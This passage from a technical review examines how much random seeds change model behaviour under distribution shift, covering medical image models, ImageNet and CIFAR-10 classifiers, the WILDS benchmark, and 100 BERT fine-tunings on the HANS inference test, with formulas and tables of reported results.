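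Two studies from November 2026 found little divergence in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) trained one such model with three seeds and scored it on images from which the researchers had erased the signs of disease. The score had a standard deviation of 0.010 on the main test of 507 cases, 0.015 on an outside set of 169 cases and 0.017 on another of 316. A test set a third of the size would be expected to have about 1.7 times the sampling noise, which is enough to explain the higher figure on the 169-case set and leaves little to explain on the 316-case set. In *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026), a model that answers questions about liver scans had a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points on familiar data and 0.47 on outside data across three seeds.

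| Study | Seeds | Standard deviation on familiar data | Standard deviation on outside data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumeshed and colleagues, retinopathy grades (kappa) | 4 | 0.009 | 0.057 | 6.3 |
| *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (study's own score) | 3 | 0.010 | 0.015 and 0.017 | 1.5 and 1.7 |
| *Beyond Attention Maps*, liver scans (accuracy, percentage points) | 3 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.3 |

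The stable models were not robust to outside data. The liver model's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 52.2%, and the average score in the lesion study fell from 0.737 to 0.391 on the larger of its outside sets. All three runs got worse together, so retraining with new seeds would not have avoided the loss, although changing another part of the pipeline might have. A low standard deviation across seeds helps anyone comparing two methods, but a hospital still has to measure how well the model works on its own patients.

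These studies may differ because the final stage of training leaves more to chance in some than in others. A network with extensive medical pretraining may need only small adjustments, which would be similar in every run. *Cracks in Embeddings* gives a reason for doubt, since CheXWorld was also pretrained and was the least stable of the four. But a second study of the move from APTOS to Messidor-2, *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, is consistent with this explanation. It left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each. When the researchers varied the portion of APTOS used for training, the standard deviation of AUC on Messidor-2 was between 0.005 and 0.012. They did not vary the seed, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of Boumeshed and colleagues.

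The choice of pretrained network made little difference to the AUC on APTOS but a large difference on the new photographs in Messidor-2. MedSigLIP, which was pretrained on medical images and text, had an AUC of about 0.985 on APTOS and 0.915 on Messidor-2. RETFound, which was pretrained on retinal images, scored 0.983 and 0.697, and EfficientNet-B0, a small general-purpose network, scored 0.981 and 0.745. Choosing the network with the highest AUC on APTOS would have selected the best one for Messidor-2, but by a margin of only 0.002. RETFound beat EfficientNet-B0 by the same margin on APTOS but did worse on Messidor-2.

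## Image classifiers and the dispute over how much the seed matters

Small test sets weakened several of the medical results. Photographs of everyday objects are easier to collect than retinal scans, so researchers can test an image classifier on tens of thousands of pictures and retrain it dozens or thousands of times. The results of these larger experiments appear to conflict. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed made a large difference on some altered photographs, while a later study with far more runs concluded that most of the variation between seeds on an ordinary test set is noise.

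### Eighty models trained on ImageNet

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* examined two classifiers that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard network, 50 times from scratch, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT (Big Transfer), a larger network that Google had pretrained on about 300 million images. All 30 copies started from the same checkpoint, so any differences among them came from fine-tuning.

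The researchers then ran two stress tests. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions, such as pixelation and motion blur, to ImageNet's validation photographs, and they used its strongest setting. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of household objects that paid volunteers took from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

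| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held-out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models differed most in accuracy on pixelated images. Their standard deviation there was 2.4 points, so one would expect the best and worst of 50 models to be about 11 points apart, a large gap when average accuracy is below 20%. The BiT models were far more accurate on pixelated images and varied less, but on low-contrast images their spread was more than twice that of the ResNet-50 models. BiT's extra size and pretraining changed which corruptions made the runs differ, but the runs still differed. Neither network varied much on images with altered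 brightness.

Held-out accuracy correlated only weakly with stress-test accuracy, so picking the run with the best ImageNet score would have done little to improve accuracy on pixelated images.

Accuracy on ObjectNet varied little between models, but the models often disagreed about individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures on average, compared with 16% of the held-out ImageNet pictures, or 25% of those in categories that ObjectNet also contains. For BiT the figures were 25%, 6% and 9%. D'Amour and colleagues take this as a sign that stable average accuracy can conceal differences between models. But models also disagree more on harder tests, because with many possible labels two models can both be wrong in different ways. ResNet-50 was wrong about 24% of the ImageNet pictures and 74% of the ObjectNet ones, so its disagreement rate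 was roughly two-thirds of its error rate on both. For BiT that ratio rose only from 46% on ImageNet to 53% on ObjectNet. Most of the additional disagreement on ObjectNet can therefore be expected from its difficulty, and the spread in accuracy on pixelated images is much better evidence of underspecification.

### Why overparameterised networks leave so much freedom

A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the examples equally well, and something other than the data has to decide among them. The 2020 preprint analyses a case simple enough for exact mathematics, a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random:

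f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)

Here x is the input, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and each wⱼ is a random vector. Each term σ(wⱼ·x) is called a random feature. Training adjusts only the output weights aⱼ, by least squares, and selects a solution with small weights from the many that have low training error. The random vectors therefore serve as the seed.

Suppose an engineer trains two networks on the same examples, each time drawing a new set of random vectors and fitting the output weights. In high dimensions, the two networks have almost exactly the same risk on new inputs from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues then add one small fixed vector to every input, choosing its direction using their knowledge of the first network. The first network's error roughly triples, while the second's barely changes.

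A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the true relationship is linear and each fitted function is nearly linear too, so that a network's error comes from slightly wrong slopes. Let e be its vector of slope errors, and let each of the input's d coordinates vary independently around zero with variance 1. Adding a fixed vector s to every input changes the average squared error from |e|² to:

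|e|² + (e·s)²

If s points in the same direction as e, the second term equals |e|²|s|², so a shift of length 1.4 triples the error. A typical input in 80 dimensions has a length of about 9, so a shift of 1.4 is fairly small. If the other network's slope errors are the same size but in an unrelated direction, the same shift raises its error by about 2.5% on average. Networks trained on the same examples will share some of their slope error, so whoever designs the shift has to target the part that only one network has.

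The result proves that two networks with equal risk on the training distribution can still diverge under a small shift. It does not show how often natural shifts have this effect, because changes in weather or camera aren't chosen with knowledge of a particular network's weights. In the simplified calculation, a shift of the same length in a random direction would add only about 2.5% to the error of either network. But natural shifts aren't in random directions either. Pixelation, for example, removes fine detail from every picture, so if some runs depend on fine detail more than others, they will diverge. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given natural shift has this effect.

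### Sixty thousand runs on CIFAR-10

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) offers the most thorough evidence that seeds matter less than test scores suggest. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten categories, with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times at each of four durations: 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so a 0-epoch network is untrained. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. By comparison, the two leading methods were less than a point apart for most of CIFAR-10's history as a benchmark.

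To find out whether lucky seeds produce better networks, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. A network that is really better should do well on both. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the single best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

Jordan's explanation treats every test image as a biased coin. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If a run's error on one image is unrelated to its errors on the others, the error rate on n test images has the variance:

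variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image adds to this sum only if some runs classify it correctly and others don't, and it adds the most if half the runs misclassify it. Of two such images, one was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and the other in 60.7%. If the errors on the two images were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly. The observed figure was 21.83%.

After 64 epochs the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences between networks, and Jordan proves that their variance can be estimated without bias as:

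true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − predicted variance)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which is how much the runs' accuracy would vary if Jordan could test them on unlimited CIFAR-10 images. Retraining many times and keeping the network with the best test score is therefore almost useless for getting a more accurate one.

The result holds only when models are trained for long enough. After 4 epochs the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicted only 0.22, so most of the variation was real. Unstable training can also cause real variation. *PatchAdaNet* (2026), a paper on classifiers that learn new categories in stages without labels, gives results for 15 seeds of one convolutional network. The network's accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10, but from 17.9% to 28.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. This kind of variation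 is visible in ordinary test scores, so it is not underspecification.

Jordan's runs produced models that were nearly equal in accuracy but made different mistakes. After 128 epochs, two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Changing only one starting weight, by a factor of 1.001, produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14%. These results support a premise of the argument for underspecification, that the models are equally good on held-out data, and show that they are closer to equal than their raw scores suggest.

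Jordan's formula also helps to distinguish real differences between models from noise in the 2020 results. For a given average accuracy, the predicted variance is largest when every image has the same chance of error. At 19.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C's 50,000 images, independent errors could therefore produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. The ResNet-50 models' spread on pixelated images was 2.4 points, about 13 times that limit, so the models must have differed in how well they handled pixelation. Noise alone could produce the 0.2-point spread on ObjectNet, even on a test set of 50,000 images.

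### Jordan's result under deployment shift

Jordan reports that the finding fails when the test images come from a different distribution. The evidence comes from 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds, which had an average accuracy of 71.0%. Jordan estimated the true spread in their accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and four other collections by removing the part that independent errors would explain.

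| Test images | True standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images, collected to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions of objects, such as art and cartoons) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.257 |

The spread on drawings is more than seven times the spread on ordinary photographs. Jordan calculates that, with a spread that large, a group of 50 runs will usually contain two that differ by more than a point on drawings. The table also helps clarify the doubtful ObjectNet result from 2020. The differences between runs on ObjectNet are real, at least for ResNet-18, but a standard deviation of 0.179 points is unlikely to matter to most users.

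Accuracy on one shifted collection gave almost no information about accuracy on another. The strongest correlation was between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings, but scores on one accounted for only 14% of the variation in the other. For every other pair, the figure was below 1%. An engineer could select a run that is good at recognising drawings, but would have no reason to expect it to be better than average at recognising objects from odd angles.

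Jordan calls the cause of this extra variance unknown, but points to a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) that fits it. They studied logistic regression, a linear classifier. Each training step changes its weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the inputs never vary in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random starting values. This has no effect on held-out data, which don't vary in that direction either. On inputs that do, these weights make predictions differ from run to run. The theory predicts more variation between runs on drawings than on ImageNet-V2, as Jordan found.

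*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Their results varied more between seeds under larger shifts. For one probe, the standard deviation was 0.10 with a single training dataset and 0.05 after averaging results over three. Averaging would reduce independent variation by about that much anyway, so the lower figure does not mean that an individual probe became more predictable.

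Jordan therefore disagrees with D'Amour and colleagues less than their headline results suggest. Jordan's main claim is about new images from the training distribution, and both found real differences between runs on shifted images. The usual size of those differences is still in dispute, with results so far ranging from under 0.2 points on ObjectNet to 2.4 points on pixelated images.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

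A different objection comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared many pipelines. The study trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and logistic regression to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the models lay close to a straight line when one accuracy was plotted against the other. Held-out accuracy therefore predicted accuracy after these shifts well, which seems to leave little room for underspecification.

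The plots use a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range so that an improvement from 98% to 99% appears larger than one from 50% to 51%. Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2 (a new test set made in the same way), 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but not away from it.

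However, R² depends on how widely the models' held-out accuracies range. Suppose that a shift costs every model 10 points of accuracy, plus or minus a random scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. Consider a broad collection of models whose held-out accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points:

R² = 10² / (10² + 1²) ≈ 0.99

The runs of a single pipeline might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points in held-out accuracy. With the same line and the same scatter:

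R² = 0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) ≈ 0.01

In this example, held-out accuracy reliably distinguishes a good pipeline from a poor one, but it is almost no help in choosing between two runs of the good one. Even if the scatter were 2.4 points, as on the pixelated images, R² would still be about 0.95 across the broad collection.

Still, the results limit how much the seed can matter for some shifts. Miller and colleagues plotted individual runs without averaging over seeds, so any variation between seeds appears as scatter around the line. An R² of 0.997 means there is little scatter. For mild shifts such as CIFAR-10.2, finding a better pipeline therefore matters much more for performance than choosing which run to keep.

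### When the direction of a shift depends on the model

Miller and colleagues explain the straight lines with a mathematical model that also clarifies the random-features result. An input belongs to one of two classes, y = 1 or y = −1, and follows a normal distribution centred on yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift moves the centre to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to γσ. For a linear classifier with weight vector θ, their set-up implies:

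Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + (β/γσ) cos(θ, Δ)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, and cos(θ, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the shift. The first term gives the straight line. Two classifiers with the same held-out accuracy can differ in accuracy after the shift only if their cosines differ.

If Δ is random and independent of the classifier, the cosine is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny in high dimensions. Miller and colleagues simulated α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. With σ = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy before such a shift would have about 81.5% after it, and the random direction would typically change that by only 0.04 percentage points. An adversary who knows θ can choose a Δ that points in the opposite direction, which makes the cosine −1 and lowers accuracy to about 65%. Under the same shift, an equally accurate classifier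 whose weights are almost at right angles to θ would stay close to 81.5%.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how much models trained from different seeds differ when an adversary may alter their inputs. It used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change below a certain size could alter a model's answer to a given input. Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds, had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst. The paper contrasts this with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, for which Picard (2021) found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5% across 50 seeds.

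A seed that gave a robust model on one test set tended to do so on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on two datasets. Jordan had found a correlation of 3.1% for ordinary accuracy. The differences in certified robustness are therefore more than test-set noise, but the gap between 96.3% and 45.5% makes it hard to say how reliably a robust seed will give a robust model on new data.

Natural shifts lie somewhere between a random direction and one chosen by an adversary. Some of the artificial corruptions that Miller and colleagues tried broke the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted images, most clearly when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. With noise of equal strength in every direction, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they shaped the noise to vary in the same directions as natural images. This agrees with the theory of leftover random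 weights, because equal noise changes images along directions in which natural photographs hardly vary, where training has had little influence on the model.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

The clearest natural exception is Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the stress test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

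Seeds explain only part of this range. The range remained wide after Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the choice of architecture also affected performance at the new hospital in ways that held-out accuracy did not predict. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make held-out accuracy a better predictor of performance at the new hospital.

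Part of the variation may come from the test itself. Images from the same slide resemble one another, so thousands of images from one hospital are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures, accuracy after the shift varied more. Camelyon17 also has only one hospital for the final test, and a model that does badly there might do well at another.

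Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at the same data. They took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten epochs. The original seed greatly affected accuracy at the new hospital, although held-out accuracy was similar. The seed for the last layer made little difference. Training the last layer for longer tended to raise held-out accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy at the new hospital.

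The falling trend was easy to miss because it disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten epochs and combined all ten original networks. The plot then showed a vertical band of models with the same held-out accuracy and very different accuracies at the new hospital, the usual picture of underspecification. The band was real, but it hid a second problem that resembles a structural failure, in which a change that improved accuracy on data like the training data made the models worse elsewhere. Choosing among the original seeds could improve performance at the new hospital without lowering held-out accuracy, whereas improving it by stopping the last stage of training early meant giving up a little held-out accuracy.

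They also found such trade-offs, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, whose makers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that the background usually matches the species. In these cases, the model with the highest held-out accuracy tends to do badly after the shift.

### The average across the WILDS benchmark

Camelyon17 belongs to WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras and countries. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained at least three models on each dataset and compared how much the models varied with and without the shift. Across eight of the datasets, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6% on shifted data and 2.0% on unshifted data, which they describe as comparable. They conclude that underspecification was not a marked problem in most of the benchmark, and ask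 when it could be a bigger one.

The published results for individual datasets give slightly different averages, about 2.2 and 2.1 points, and two datasets account for most of both. In Camelyon17, the standard deviation was 5.2 points before the shift and 6.4 after it. In a dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images, which is scored by a correlation, it was 0.06 both before and after. Without these two datasets, both averages are about 0.9 points. Since three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, the results can rule out a large, general increase but not a moderate one in any particular dataset.

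The design of WILDS also makes underspecification less likely to appear. Most of its datasets include training examples from many sources, such as hundreds of cameras, which gives a model more information about which cues are reliable. Koh and colleagues also used a separate validation set of shifted data to choose when to stop training and to select other settings. They suggest that these two features may explain why they saw so little extra variation. An engineer with data from one source and only ordinary held-out examples has neither advantage.

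Koh and colleagues left two text datasets out of the average because the shifted scores for these datasets come from small subgroups, where scores vary more by chance. In one of the datasets, models must label online comments as toxic or not. The standard deviation was 0.1 points for overall accuracy and 3.6 points for accuracy on the group where models did worst. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger spread, because by Jordan's formula, independent errors could produce it only if that group had no more than about 190 of the dataset's 448,000 comments.

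## Text classifiers: a hundred BERT models and the rules they learned

Changing the seed usually moved an image classifier's accuracy on shifted pictures by a few points at most. Some language models differ far more. In one experiment, 100 copies of a model had nearly the same held-out accuracy, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence ranged from 0% to 66%. The test checks for a specific shortcut, so its results also show what the copies had learned differently more clearly than results on blurred photographs do.

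### A shortcut that works on ordinary sentences

The task is natural language inference. A model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. A common training set is MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 392,000 labelled pairs. In one pair, the premise "Finally she turned back to him" entails the hypothesis "She turned to him".

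A model could get this pair right without understanding either sentence, by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, as it does here. This shortcut fails if the premise is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis is "The lawyer visited the doctor", which uses the same words but does not follow from the premise.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. Even the exceptions may do little to discourage a model from learning it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model could handle these with a second shortcut that treats a missing negation as a contradiction.

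The shortcut also applies to very few pairs. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) later found full word overlap in 2,380 of 391,722 MNLI pairs, of which 241, or 0.06% of the data, were not entailments. At that rate, the MNLI development set, which researchers use as held-out data, would have about six such exceptions among its 9,815 pairs. A model that got all six wrong would lose only 0.06 percentage points of accuracy. The data therefore contain too few exceptions to separate a model that uses the shortcut from one that follows the grammar. The failure is not structural, because the model that follows the grammar would do no worse on held-out data.

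To separate them, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 pairs each, and covers three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words.
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
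- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each shortcut, half of the templates produce pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and half produce pairs where it gives the wrong one. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neutral" as the same answer, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. All four answered "entailment" to almost everything. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctor and the lawyer, but that score came from a single fine-tuning run.

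### One hundred fine-tunings

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, starting each run from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels.

The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set, but their overall accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS pairs for which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The table shows the results for the five constructions in that group.

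| Construction | Example (the first sentence does not entail the second) | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
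| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |

BERT's 0% on swaps in the first study was therefore at the bottom of a wide range. With another seed, the researchers might have reported that BERT got most swaps right.

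The formula Jordan used for image classifiers, which treats each test item as an independent biased coin, helps separate real differences from noise. On the development set, two of the 100 models gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average. With disagreement on the other 6.9%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.19 points. The expected gap between the best and worst of 100 runs would then be up to about 0.9 points, and the observed gap was 1.2. Most of the small spread in held-out accuracy could therefore be noise. For subject-object swaps, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points, but the observed standard deviation was 17.

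The errors on HANS are clearly not independent. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that such tests contain very similar examples, so a model's predictions on them are correlated. If all the swaps were equally difficult, an average correlation of about 0.19 between errors on any two of them would be enough to produce the 17-point spread. The test is like one question asked 1,000 times in slightly different words, so a modest difference between models becomes a large difference in score. The difference is still real, because users who wrote many sentences of that form would get very different results from different copies.

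All 100 models failed on sentence pairs with passives, but MNLI contains so few of these pairs that a model could score just as well without making the mistake. The mistake may instead come from the pretrained network or the training procedure, which all 100 runs shared.

Earlier experiments had found similar divergence on artificial tasks. For example, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but their scores on one altered test ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. In those experiments, the researchers deliberately left out the training examples that would have shown which rule was right. Nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous, so the result from McCoy and colleagues is better evidence that the problem arises in ordinary practice.

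### Five pretrainings with twenty fine-tunings each

The 100 models all started from one pretrained checkpoint, so the experiment could not show what a different pretraining run would have changed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* varied the pretraining too. The researchers pretrained BERT-large, a bigger version of the network, five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on held-out pairs from the same genres as the training data.

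The stress tests were HANS and a collection by Naik and colleagues, which adds spelling errors or meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to ordinary pairs. On most of these tests, accuracy varied much more than it did on MNLI. To judge how much of the variation came from pretraining, the researchers calculated an F statistic for each test. The preprint's text defines F as the variance between pretrainings divided by the variance within them, but its table captions define it the other way round. The text must be right, because with five groups of 20 models, its definition gives the p ≈ 0.001 that the preprint reports for the HANS value of 4.95, while the reverse definition would give p > 0.05.

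F also depends on how many models are in each group, so a value of 4.95 does not mean that pretraining mattered five times as much as fine-tuning. If V₁ is the variance due to the pretraining seed and V₂ is the variance due to the fine-tuning seed, then approximately:

F ≈ 1 + 20 × V₁/V₂

Solving for V₁/(V₁ + V₂) gives the share of the variance that comes from the pretraining seed. The table lists this share, calculated from some of the preprint's results, and the rank correlation between each score and accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs.

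| Stress test | F | Share of variance from pretraining | Rank correlation with held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 4.95 | 16% | 0.07 |
| Added word overlap | 9.99 | 31% | 0.08 |
| Numerical reasoning | 12.02 | 36% | 0.18 |
| Added negation | 19.62 | 48% | 0.17 |
| Spelling errors | 25.11 | 55% | 0.40 |

These shares are rough estimates because five pretraining runs are too few to measure variance well. Even so, pretraining seems to have mattered less for HANS than for spelling errors. Fine-tuning one pretrained checkpoint many times would show most of the possible variation on HANS, but perhaps less than half of it on misspelled text.

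Held-out accuracy did not predict scores well on most of the stress tests, though it was somewhat useful for spelling errors. The stress tests also predicted one another poorly. HANS scores had rank correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on all the other tests. Noise probably does not fully explain this, because some scores were quite repeatable. When the researchers ran the spelling test and a test with antonyms on two sets of sentences from different genres, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.8 for each test. An engineer who chose the best of the 100 models on HANS would therefore have learned almost nothing about how it handled spelling errors or negation.

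### Reliance on gender stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned the five checkpoints to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning and, separately, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They again fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times per task. The stress tests contrasted sentences that differed only in gender. For example, a model might rate a sentence about a mechanic as more similar to a sentence about a man than to the same sentence about a woman. The researchers measured this gap for many occupations and correlated it with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. A correlation of zero would mean that the model's gender gaps did not follow those statistics.

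The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 similarity models and from 0.26 to 0.51 across the 100 pronoun models. Earlier work on pronouns had found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed changed the correlation about as much as changing the model type. Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21 for similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. By the same calculation as before, the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in gender correlation on the similarity task and 26% on the pronoun task.

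The five checkpoints differed before fine-tuning. On StereoSet, a test in which a language model chooses between stereotyped, unstereotyped and nonsensical ways to complete a text, their overall scores spanned 3.35 points. This was more than the range among the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues repeated the pronoun test with more pretraining seeds. They pretrained the smaller BERT-base 25 times, then trained five pronoun classifiers on top of each checkpoint without changing its weights. Accuracy was fairly steady, at 62.6% with a spread of 1.2 points, but the gender correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They attribute much of this range to the pretraining seed. Pretraining should matter more here than in the 2020 experiment, because the later training could not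 alter the pretrained network.

Sellam and colleagues then continued pretraining each checkpoint on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, while accuracy changed by less than half a point. The models could therefore reach nearly the same accuracy with a weaker gendered association, which is further evidence that the failure was not structural.

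### Two basins in the loss landscape

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many different settings of a network's weights with equally low training loss. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea on the same 100 models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. If each possible setting of the weights is a location on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground, then training moves downhill. Two models with the same loss may lie in the same valley, called a basin, or in separate basins with a ridge between them.

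To look for a ridge, Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two trained models, A and B, in varying proportions:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

Here θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights. As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from B to A. The researchers measured the loss of the mixed network at steps of one-tenth, using 512 MNLI pairs. The height of the barrier is the most by which the loss L rises above a straight line drawn between the two end values:

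barrier = maximum over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

If the loss does not rise along the line between two models, they have linear mode connectivity. To detect smaller rises, Juneja and colleagues also measured the highest barrier between any two points on the line, which they called the convexity gap. They calculated this gap for every pair of models and used a clustering algorithm to group models with small gaps between them. The algorithm received no information about HANS.

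Juneja and colleagues found a group of 12 models and a group of 88. On the HANS pairs for which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, the small group averaged 9.6% accuracy and the large group 30.1%. They concluded that the small group largely ignored word order and grammar, while the large group used some syntax. The large group still scored well below the 50% that guessing would give, and its models tended to misapply the constituent shortcut, which requires some knowledge of grammar.

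The difference between the two groups explains only about 29% of the variance in accuracy on these pairs, calculated from their sizes, averages and standard deviations. Nearly all the rest is variation within the larger group, where the standard deviation was still 11 points. The groups also differed slightly in held-out accuracy, at 83.9% and 84.4%. That half-point gap is more than twice the standard deviation within either group, so an engineer who discarded the runs with the lowest MNLI scores would probably have removed many of the 12 without knowing about HANS, but most of the variation in HANS scores would have remained.

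Results from two other tasks were mixed. Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also fell into two groups, but the groups' average scores on a test with scrambled word order were close, at 43.6 and 42.4. On a grammar task, one of 48 models was separated from the rest, and it did better than all of them on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

Juneja and colleagues also note that the barriers may not explain the differences in behaviour, because the distance between two models' weights predicted behaviour about as well. They also found curved paths between the two groups along which the loss hardly rose, so the basins are separate only along straight lines. The barriers are a useful sign that two models have learned different rules, but weaker evidence of why they did.

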